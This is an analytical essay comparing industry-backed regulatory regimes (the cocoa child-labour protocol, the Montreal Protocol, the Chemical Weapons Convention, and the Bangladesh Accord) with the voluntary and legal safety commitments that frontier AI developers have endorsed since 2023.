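| July 2008 | Certification covering half of the two countries' cocoa areas | Surveys of areas growing half of the crop, but no completed verification |
| End of 2010 | Independently verified certification of both countries' whole cocoa sectors | The parties set a new goal in September 2010 |
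| 2020 | A 70 per cent cut in the worst forms of child labour in the two countries | A larger share of children doing such work than in 2008–09 |

The politicians complained about the first delay but accepted it. In their joint statement with the industry, Harkin and Engel (2005) said they were disappointed, though Engel added that he was "comfortable that the industry is committed to moving forward". Harkin mentioned that an industry-funded oversight group had just published a discouraging report, and the parties agreed to appoint an independent overseer. The companies promised more than $5 million a year, or a little over $3 per family, for certification and for programmes to help the region's 1.5 million cocoa-farming families.

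The 2010 goal was better than the earlier ones because it called for less child labour instead of more surveys. But the reduction was to come "through joint efforts by key stakeholders", which spread the responsibility and let companies and governments blame each other for missing the goal.

### What the 2020 survey found

The US Department of Labor paid NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, to measure the results. NORC questioned 2,809 heads of household and 5,552 children during the 2018–19 harvest, according to its report *Assessing Child Labor in West Africa Cocoa Farming*. It estimated that 1.56 million children in the two countries were doing child labour in cocoa, and that 95 per cent of them did hazardous work.

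Among all farming families in cocoa areas, the share of children doing such labour had risen from 31 per cent in 2008–09 to 45 per cent. It rose from 23 to 38 per cent in Côte d'Ivoire and from 44 to 55 per cent in Ghana. These figures come from the International Cocoa Initiative's *ICI technical summary of NORC Report*. The Protocol created this foundation, and the industry pays for much of its work.

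About 94 per cent of the children worked for their parents or other relatives, and most were not slaves. They worked about eight hours a week on average. School attendance in Côte d'Ivoire had risen from 58 to 80 per cent. But the share of children exposed to farm chemicals had grown from 5 to 24 per cent, and 35 per cent of those doing hazardous work reported cuts or wounds.

### The dispute over the comparison

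Reuters obtained an early draft of the report, which gave a figure of more than 2 million children. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Child labour increases over the decade on cocoa farms* reproduces part of the Reuters story. Ghana's cocoa regulator rejected the method. In Green America's *NGOs* (2020), campaign groups asked whether the industry and governments were watering down the findings.

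A group of independent experts found, however, that earlier surveys had weighted their samples wrongly and so exaggerated the number of children. NORC therefore warned against comparing its total with the earlier ones. Some of the trade press made the comparison anyway. Confectionery Production's *NORC study on child labour in Ghana and Ivory Coast cocoa production* reported that child labour "had in fact decreased".

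The industry's main reply was that cocoa farming had expanded. In ConfectioneryNews' *World Cocoa Foundation says chocolate companies are committed to tackling causes* (2020), Richard Scobey, president of the World Cocoa Foundation, an industry group, said that output had grown by more than 60 per cent over ten years without a similar surge in child labour. The share of farming families in these areas that grew cocoa had risen from 55 to 86 per cent, so more children lived on farms where they could do this work.

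A rough calculation supports Scobey. If only children in cocoa-growing families did cocoa work, and these families were the same size as others, then about 56 per cent of their children did cocoa work in 2008–09 (31 divided by 55) and 52 per cent in 2018–19 (45 divided by 86). The survey's direct figure for 2018–19 was 50 per cent. Nearly all of the rise could therefore have come from families switching to cocoa. The share of children in child labour hardly changed in areas that already produced a lot of cocoa, but rose from 6 to 33 per cent in areas that produced little.

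NORC's *Increase In Hazardous Child Labor In Cocoa Production* (2020) adds that hazardous child labor in cocoa-growing families had not significantly increased since 2013–14, and that projects to reduce it may have helped. The evidence for this comes from Côte d'Ivoire, where households in nine communities with several projects were 28 percentage points less likely to have a child in hazardous work than households in nine similar communities with none. That comparison is too small to show what the projects would do across two countries.

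Even allowing for this, the 70 per cent goal was missed. To have met it with 1.48 million children still in hazardous work, the two countries would have had to start with about 4.9 million. Even the inflated survey of 2013–14 had found only 2.1 million in child labour, according to ConfectioneryNews' *NORC final report released* (2020). Scobey himself had admitted that the industry was not on track. The companies also bought the extra cocoa, so they contributed to the expansion.

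### How the threat disappeared

The chocolate companies got their benefit in 2001, when the labelling bill died, but their main promise was not due until 2005. When firms make promises to avoid a law, the chance of that law affects how much they promise, but whether they keep their promises depends on how likely a law is when they fall due.

By then Harkin and Engel would have needed a new bill. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2005 that they might seek one if they decided the companies had broken their commitments. But the scandal was five years old, and because the Protocol carried their names, declaring it a failure would have meant admitting their own mistake. Instead, they and the industry issued joint statements and replaced each missed deadline with a later one, and Congress never took up the label again.

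The lawmakers could have maintained the threat of regulation by passing a law with a delayed start that would lapse if independent auditors confirmed by July 2005 that the companies had a working certification system. The companies would then have had to set up that system to avoid the law, rather than only having to avoid another scandal.

Binding rules came much later. American law already banned imports made with forced labour, but it exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity, including cocoa. Congress removed the exemption in 2016. In October 2020 Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire began charging buyers a premium of about $400 a tonne, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Africa*. The industry had opposed higher prices but now supported them.

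The European Union has adopted three relevant laws:

- A 2023 regulation against deforestation also requires importers to show that cocoa growers obeyed local laws, including labour laws. The EU has repeatedly postponed it.
- A 2024 directive requires large companies to look for abuses such as child labour in their supply chains and deal with them. The EU later limited it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, which have until July 2029 to comply.
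- Another 2024 regulation bans products made with forced labour from December 2027. It should cover trafficked children but few of those who help on their parents' farms.

In early December 2026, 25 years after the Protocol, chocolate companies did not yet have to comply with any of the three.

### Whether a better law was available

Defenders of the Protocol can argue that it did not replace much. The House had voted for $250,000 to design a label, not for a ban on cocoa from farms that used children, and the Senate might have rejected even that. American officials could not have inspected more than a million small farms in West Africa. The United States also bought only about a fifth of Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa exports, so farmers could have sold to Europe instead.

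A label about slavery would also have missed most of the problem. A 2002 survey found about 284,000 children working in hazardous conditions on cocoa farms in four West African countries. Only about 12,000 of the children working on Ivorian cocoa farms had no family ties to the farmer, which the International Labour Organization took as a sign of trafficking. Chocolate from farms where children sprayed pesticides for their parents could have carried an accurate label. The Protocol at least covered such work and funded some help. By 2008 its foundation was active in 223 communities.

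These are good reasons to doubt that the label would have achieved much by itself. But the companies evidently thought it worth avoiding, probably because shoppers would have wondered why a bar didn't have it. To use the label, they would have had to trace their beans to particular farms, which the Protocol's surveys never required.

Congress may have failed to act later because it never had the votes for a stricter law or because the Protocol removed the urgency. It did eventually pass a relevant law in 2016, though that law was about forced labour in general. Congress probably would not have passed a strong law in 2001 even without the Protocol, but the Protocol made it easier for Congress to stop trying after the companies missed their deadlines.

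## Industry-backed agreements that proved strict

Responsible Care and the cocoa protocol left firms largely free to decide how much to change. Other agreements with industry support required much more. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led governments to ban the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 opened private chemical plants to international inspectors. Under the Bangladesh Accord of 2013, trade unions could take clothing brands to binding arbitration. Three successes are not enough to establish how often firms back strict rules, but they show that industry support does not always produce a weak regime.

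### How DuPont came to support limits on CFCs

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, and to clean electronics. The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but asked lawmakers to wait two or three years for that research, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

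In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, and US federal agencies then phased out most of the remaining aerosol uses. European governments rejected this approach. American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market and had more factories than they needed, which kept prices low for over a decade. DuPont therefore had good reason to want any further limits to apply to its foreign competitors too.

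In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed restricting other uses of CFCs and eventually banning them. DuPont helped set up a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan. The threat soon faded, because the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules and scientists had lowered their estimates of future ozone loss. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. In its position statement, DuPont later explained that it had expected any damage to be gradual, leaving time for more research.

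In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which revived the threat of regulation. By the following summer EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. A DuPont manager and the director of the trade association concluded that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 the association announced its support for international limits, and DuPont did the same.

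DuPont also expected to make money from the change. CFCs had become cheap bulk chemicals with thin profits, while the substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times as much. Few customers would pay that until governments restricted CFCs, but after that the higher price would matter little. If the CFC in a refrigerator made up 1 per cent of its cost, for example, a tenfold price increase would add only 9 per cent. Small producers without large research budgets would struggle to compete. In the acceptance model, DuPont hoped to earn back more than it spent, so its support did not depend on mild rules.

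Still, DuPont wanted a slow transition. It had endorsed a limit on growth and preferred to take 20 to 30 years to switch completely, whereas the EPA wanted ten. The treaty that governments signed in September 1987 required a freeze at 1986 levels, a 20 per cent cut from mid-1993 and a 50 per cent cut from mid-1998, according to the original text in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 2*. DuPont supported the treaty partly because American law might have required a faster phase-out.

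In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, said the company had acted as soon as hard evidence appeared. Maxwell and Briscoe add that managers expected the findings to bring tighter rules anyway and wanted public credit for moving first.

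*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) gives DuPont's decision more weight. The report did not prescribe a policy, and DuPont could have insisted, as most firms that used CFCs did, that a 50 per cent cut was enough. Its break with them made a complete ban easier for governments to adopt. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* argues, more critically, that the chemical industry had always meant to control the market for replacements. That may be true, but a company can profit from a rule that also achieves its purpose.

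### Trade bans and votes that bind objectors

The Montreal Protocol was not especially strict when it was adopted in 1987. It became strict because governments could tighten it and because countries that stayed out lost much of their trade in ozone-depleting chemicals.

The original Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and any member that did not formally object to the list had to ban imports of those products from non-members. A country that stayed out to protect its own CFC factories would therefore lose foreign customers for the chemicals and possibly for its refrigerators. Later changes also banned exports to non-members. Members could exempt a non-member that followed the rules and supplied data to prove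 it.

The current version, in UNEP's *Article 4*, also covers governments that join the treaty but reject later additions to it. If a member does not accept the controls on a chemical, the others must treat it as a non-member when they trade in that chemical. A government can still refuse, but its firms then lose part of their market.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without unanimous consent. They must first try to reach consensus. Under the original rule, if they failed, two thirds of those voting could decide, as long as they represented at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The decision then bound every member, including those that voted against it, and normally took effect after six months.

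The current rule, in UNEP's *Article 2*, replaces the consumption test with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries. If 60 governments vote, 40 of them from developing countries, a proposal needs 40 votes, including at least 21 from developing countries and 11 from the other 20. Nine of those 20 could vote against it and still lose. In the Kimberley Process, one objection would block it. Governments have generally agreed on adjustments by consensus, but a government that others can outvote has less power to demand concessions.

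In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries up to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that the Copenhagen adjustments were binding on all parties. Adding a new chemical, however, requires an amendment to the treaty, which each government can decide whether to accept. The trade rules put pressure on governments that don't accept it.

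### Where the producers had more influence

Firms that used CFCs also helped make a complete ban practical. Electronics manufacturers had called the solvent CFC-113 essential, but some soon found other ways to clean circuit boards or redesigned their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. Falkner reports that world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. If governments had relied on the industry's early statements, they would have set a much slower timetable.

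Chemical producers had more success promoting substitutes for CFCs to makers of refrigerators and air conditioners, with whom they worked closely. They promoted two families of chemicals: HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less than CFCs, and HFCs, which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Greenpeace helped a struggling East German manufacturer sell refrigerators that used hydrocarbons instead. By 1996 these had 90 per cent of the German household market, but American safety rules effectively kept them out of the United States. The refrigeration industry's reliance on HCFCs and HFCs slowed efforts to phase them out. Governments did not agree to limit HFCs under the Protocol until 2016.

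In 1990 the US Congress taxed producers' windfall profits on CFCs and set limits on HCFCs, including an eventual ban on the most widely used one. DuPont had argued that it needed HCFCs for the transition away from CFCs. Its support in 1986 had helped start a process that went further and faster than it wanted.

The Montreal Protocol's limits are strict, but its checks on compliance are weaker. Governments report their own production and trade, and no international inspectors visit factories. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main banned chemicals, had been rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery became public, but scientists detected the breach only because it was large enough to change the atmosphere.

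### What chemical firms contributed to the weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). It bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy all they have. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, also have to visit ordinary factories, because many ingredients of poison gas have peaceful uses.

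During the negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies worried about being associated with poison gas and about inspectors learning their trade secrets. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives met government officials from dozens of countries and publicly supported a complete ban. Trade associations advised negotiators on how plants worked and which quantities of a chemical mattered. Companies also let governments carry out trial inspections at their plants, which showed how inspectors could look for weapons without seeing every formula.

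Supporting a ban was easier for these firms than it had been for DuPont, because poison gas was not a significant part of their business. Under the Convention, they mainly had to do paperwork, host inspections and give up some trade, while armies had to give up their weapons. The industry's support is therefore better evidence that firms will accept intrusive checks than that they will give up a profitable product.

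The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and sets different rules for each. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, and allows only small quantities for purposes such as medical research. The table shows the main rules for commercial plants.

| Chemicals | Plant must declare | Inspectors may visit | Minimum notice | Usual maximum visit |
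|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, for example thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Above 1 tonne a year | Above 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3, for example phosgene, used in plastics and once as a weapon | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Most other organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes, or 30 for some types | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

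A few especially dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals have much lower thresholds. Each year firms declare their activities to their government, which passes the declarations to the OPCW. During a routine inspection, inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records and equipment, and check that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. This is much closer to independent verification than a Kimberley review, because the government has to let the inspectors in.

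An annex protects trade secrets. Inspectors may ask only for information they need to check compliance, and they face penalties if they disclose it. A firm can cover unrelated equipment, and sample analysis can be limited to checking for listed chemicals. These protections seem reasonable, since a firm could otherwise lose a valuable process to a competitor. Some other limits are harder to defend. Five days' notice of a visit gives a plant time to hide evidence, and a single day is short for examining a large site.

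Governments weakened the checks further when they put the Convention into national law. The United States forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis, and its president can refuse an inspection on national security grounds. American firms submitted their first declarations about three years late because Congress and federal agencies were slow to adopt the necessary laws and rules. The industry had lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. American exporters would have lost sales if their country had stayed out, because members were due to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members in 2000.

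### An inspection power nobody wanted to use

Routine inspections cover declared sites, but a government planning to cheat would probably use an undeclared one. Any member can therefore request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection and needs a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes, to do so. The accused government cannot veto the visit, but it can keep inspectors off the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, and it can restrict what they see if it offers other evidence of compliance.

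In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. By 1991 it was seeking more protection for sensitive military sites. The firms also wanted to protect their secrets, but governments had their own reasons to accept less access.

No government requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in 2018 instead of launching airstrikes after a chemical attack in Douma. A government may hesitate because the request could reveal its intelligence sources, and because inspectors who arrive too late to find anything would seem to clear the accused. The power to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but it is hard to tell how much.

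Routine methods can miss undeclared sites, as they may have in Syria. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but inspectors doubted for years that the declaration was complete. They gained much better access after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) reports that its staff have visited 20 locations since March 2025 and that Syria may have been required to declare at least two of them.

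Members did act against Syria over its allies' objections. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks, and in 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. They can also change the lists of chemicals by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. But negotiators made the provisions that most worried firms and governments the hardest to change. Changing the core rules on confidentiality or challenge inspections requires a full amendment, which one negative vote can block.

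### Two responses to Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private auditors had recently approved two of the factories inside under a voluntary code of conduct. Five months before the collapse, a fire at another factory, Tazreen, had killed 112 workers.

Before the Rana Plaza disaster, unions and campaigners had drafted a binding safety agreement, but too few brands would sign it. The American retailer Gap contributed to the text in 2011 and then refused to join, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. In October 2012 it chose to run its own monitoring instead. The disaster increased the pressure on brands, and more than 200 of them, most from outside North America, then signed a similar agreement, the Accord.

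Gap and Walmart led a group of North American companies that objected to the Accord's legal force. In July 2013 the group set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) compared the two schemes using 69 interviews with brands, unions, factory owners and others. The table combines its findings with the text of the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013).

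| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Equal union and company seats, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization | A company-led board with outside experts; unions only advised |
| Binding duties on brands | Fees, repair deadlines for suppliers, orders for at least two years if commercially viable | Fees |
| Disputes with brands | Majority vote, then binding arbitration | No binding arbitration |
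| Inspectors | A chief inspector independent of companies, unions and factories | Specialist inspectors under the company-led scheme |
| Publication | Inspection reports within six weeks | Inspection reports online |
| Factories covered, October 2016 | 1,646 | 770, about half of them also in the Accord |
| Factories cut off by September 2016 | 41 | 97 |

The Accord's governing committee could stop the chief inspector from publishing a report only in cases of clear misconduct or incompetence. When an inspector ordered repairs, each brand had to make its supplier carry them out on time. A supplier that refused would receive warnings and then lose its orders from every brand in the Accord. The brands also had to offer suppliers terms that made the repairs affordable.

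This last duty mattered because factory owners had to carry out the repairs but had no vote on the Accord's committee. Each brand paid at most $500,000 a year to run the scheme. A brand's other costs depended on how much it raised the prices it paid suppliers or helped them with loans and grants. The signatories could therefore pass much of the cost to firms that had not signed, although they could not abandon suppliers to avoid paying.

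The Alliance was not always the weaker scheme in practice. By the autumn of 2016 it had cut off about 13 per cent of its factories, against 2.5 per cent in the Accord. The Alliance may have been stricter, or the Accord may have done more to help its factories make repairs. The Alliance also paid workers more quickly when a factory closed, often within days. Some union officials preferred its payments of up to two months' wages to the larger sums that Accord unions had to negotiate.

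The Accord was better at giving workers a way to defend themselves. At one Dhaka factory, managers forced nine workers out after they raised safety concerns. The Accord investigated for six months and ordered the factory to reinstate them with back pay, and the factory complied to keep its customers. At another factory, the owner refused a similar order and closed the business. The workers received severance pay but lost their jobs.

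The Accord came first, and competition with it also made the Alliance stricter, though in other cases a mild alternative can help firms avoid a strict rule. Critics constantly compared the two, and because many factories belonged to both, the schemes agreed on common inspection standards. The Alliance added a labour committee and some protection from retaliation.

### Taking brands to arbitration

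In 2016 the international union federations IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two brands. They argued that the brands had neither made suppliers carry out repairs on time nor offered them terms that made the repairs affordable, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2017) reports that the unions also wanted hazard pay for workers.

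The brands argued that the tribunal could not hear the claims. In September 2017 it ruled that it could, but kept the brands' names confidential, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). Both brands settled before the main hearing, planned for March 2018. One agreed to pay $300,000 to a fund for supporting workers and $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, according to IndustriALL, which is about $13,000 per factory.

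The cases show that unions could obtain money from a brand without its government's help. But each case took between 21 months and two years, and only two of more than 200 brands faced one. Because both brands settled, the tribunal never decided how much a brand must pay to make repairs affordable. The brands also avoided much of the bad publicity because their names were kept secret.

### Whether the factories became safer

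By the spring of 2018, both schemes reported that factories had fixed more than four fifths of the hazards inspectors had found. But these figures count a missing fire door and a weak column as one hazard each, and the more serious structural problems, the kind that made Rana Plaza collapse, took longer to fix. Hepburn found in a student thesis that about half of the structural problems in the Accord's data were still unfixed shortly before the scheme was due to end, many of them more than two years late.

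Donaghey and Reinecke thought the best sign of success was that Bangladesh's garment factories had suffered no other major industrial accident since Rana Plaza. But disasters on that scale are rare. If one happened every three years on average, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance of three and a half years without one. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) credits the Accord's legal force and the unions' role with sweeping improvements in building safety. That explanation is plausible, but the Alliance also reported extensive repairs without legal force or a union role.

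The best causal evidence concerns one part of the Alliance's programme. The economist Laura Boudreau worked with its member brands to enforce a Bangladeshi law on safety committees in factories chosen at random from a sample of 84. Compliance with the law rose and safety improved slightly, mainly at well-managed factories. The experiment shows that pressure from buyers can work, but it did not compare the Alliance with the Accord, which would be difficult because the schemes shared standards and many factories.

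The Accord's powers also depended on brands agreeing to renew it. After the first five years, 193 brands signed up again, according to an LSE article. Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government opposed the Accord staying in the country, and in 2020 it handed its local work to a new council whose members include factory owners. Later agreements kept binding arbitration between unions and brands.

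### Five features compared

The three agreements differ in how far they have five features that could make a regime strict.

| Feature | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside threat to firms | Strong: American law | Moderate: reputation and lost exports | Strong: public anger after a disaster |
| Independent inspectors | No | Yes | Yes |
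| Automatic penalties | Trade bans on outsiders | Trade limits on outsiders | Loss of orders for unsafe factories, after warnings |
| Rules that can be tightened over objections | Yes, for listed chemicals | Partly | Partly, by committee vote |
| A seat with power for those at risk | No | No | Yes |

The industries behind these agreements all faced some outside threat, though it was weakest for the Convention. For the Accord the threat was temporary, since public attention to Bangladesh faded within a few years, but by then the brands had signed commitments that unions could enforce. Firms under the cocoa protocol still had almost no binding commitments when attention moved on.

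Each agreement also cuts off some trade without a new international decision. The Kimberley Process has a trade ban too, so a ban alone can't make a regime strict. Under the Montreal Protocol and the Convention, the ban applies automatically to countries that stay out, while members that break the rules face slower procedures in which other governments must decide what to do. The Accord was tougher on factories than on brands, which lost nothing until somebody brought a case.

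Independent inspectors are useful but not always essential. The Montreal Protocol worked without them because a few large companies made most CFCs and scientists could measure the total amount in the air. Inspectors would matter more in a regime whose breaches could not be detected this way. The people most at risk also did not need their own seat when their governments wanted strict rules. Bangladeshi workers could not rely on their government to want them. Even under the Accord, their representation was limited, as only 65 of about 1,500 factories had a registered union at the time of the Rana Plaza disaster.

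These agreements differed most clearly from the diamond scheme in that no single member could block every important decision. Two thirds of the governments could tighten the limits on CFCs, the OPCW's members could suspend Syria's voting rights, and unions could start arbitration against a brand even if it objected. But these powers helped only when somebody was willing to use them. Governments can demand a challenge inspection but chose not to, even against Syria, whereas the unions had members in the factories and went to arbitration within about three years of signing the Accord.

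## What frontier AI developers have endorsed

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have publicly supported many rules since 2023. Most are promises the companies can rewrite themselves. The main exceptions are laws in the European Union and California. None of the international commitments the developers have endorsed comes with inspectors or penalties.

### International commitments

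In *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023) called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new authority would oversee any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their release. They also suggested that governments might agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year.

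This would have been stricter than anything developers have since joined, but it concerned future systems much more powerful than those on sale. OpenAI was less keen on rules for its existing products. In 2022 it had sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. According to Time's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), some of the changes OpenAI asked for appeared in a later draft of the EU's AI law.

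AI developers made their most important international promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that defined the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable without better safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

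That promise is demanding as written, but each company chooses its own threshold. OpenAI, for example, requires stronger safeguards once a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons. Another company could set its threshold higher or test for it differently. Basel II gave banks similar freedom to estimate their own risks, but supervisors wrote the formula and had to approve each bank's system, whereas nobody approves a Seoul framework. Companies also promised to be open about how they apply their frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

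Later summits have added little on severe risks. In New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers voluntarily promised to publish anonymised statistics about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in different languages. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, but neither can impose rules on companies.

The American and Chinese governments have also begun to talk about AI safety. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applauds these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline could help both governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't limit what companies build.

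### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe. The strictest duties apply to models that could pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and the developers also had separate workshops.

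Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but it must show compliance in some other way.

Under the safety chapter, a company has to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It decides what level of risk is acceptable, as under the Seoul commitments, but it must explain the decision to the European Commission's AI Office. It also has to hire outside evaluators, unless it can't find anyone qualified or can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

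The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, though companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can demand documents, test models and order companies to withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the law, not the code, but a company that departs from the code loses its simplest way to show that it complies with the law.

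### American commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. They agreed to test models for dangers before release, with outside help, and to protect model weights, the numerical files needed to run a copy of a model. They also promised to share information about risks and to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best on the market at the time.

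Some of these promises required little change. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists an assessment of GPT-4 and Claude from March 2023, four months before the White House announcement. OpenAI also dates its support for independent testing to the launch of GPT-4 that month. Outside testing was therefore existing practice for OpenAI and Anthropic, though it may have been a bigger step for companies that joined later.

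California went further in September 2025 with a law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The year before, the governor had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed that bill, while Anthropic won amendments to it and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

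On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". The one-page text provides for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

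Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that companies would start with internal risk reviews, then bring in outside auditors and evaluators, and that their boards would independently review the resulting reports. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes him as calling the deal "a start". All the signatories except xAI had already promised outside testing in 2023. Board review is a newer idea, but directors are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

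The table compares these commitments.

| | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | Who may publish | Cost of a breach | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | No risk threshold | Companies | Companies | Bad publicity | Each company, by dropping its promise |
| Seoul, 2024 | Each company | Companies, sometimes with outside help | Companies | Bad publicity | Each company, by revising its framework |
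| EU law and code, 2025 | EU law decides which models are covered; each company decides what risk is acceptable | AI Office and, usually, outside evaluators | Companies publish summaries; the AI Office sees full reports | Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, or withdrawal of the model | EU lawmakers for the law, the Commission for the code |
| California, 2025 | Each company | State officials, mainly from companies' reports | Companies, which can remove trade secrets | Up to $1 million per violation | State legislature |
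| White House Accord, 2026 | Each company | Internal reviewers, outside evaluators and boards | Auditors report to boards | No legal penalty | The signatories |

In theory, a company that breaks a public promise could also face a lawsuit for deceiving consumers, but most of these promises are so general that the suit would be hard to win.

### How companies have scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight 2023 promises into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what all 16 companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half.

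The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent. The study scored only public evidence, so a company that scored zero may have good security that it prefers not to describe. But an outsider can't tell such a company from a careless one, and the commitments gave nobody the right to find out. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

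In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that followed the Seoul summit. They assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from things that no developer does. Hardly any company put a number on the risk it would tolerate or said clearly what would make it pause development.

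In the Seoul text, companies committed to much less than these criteria require, so a low score shows how much freedom the promise left a company, not that it broke its promise. The study also judged written frameworks, so its scores don't measure how well companies followed them.

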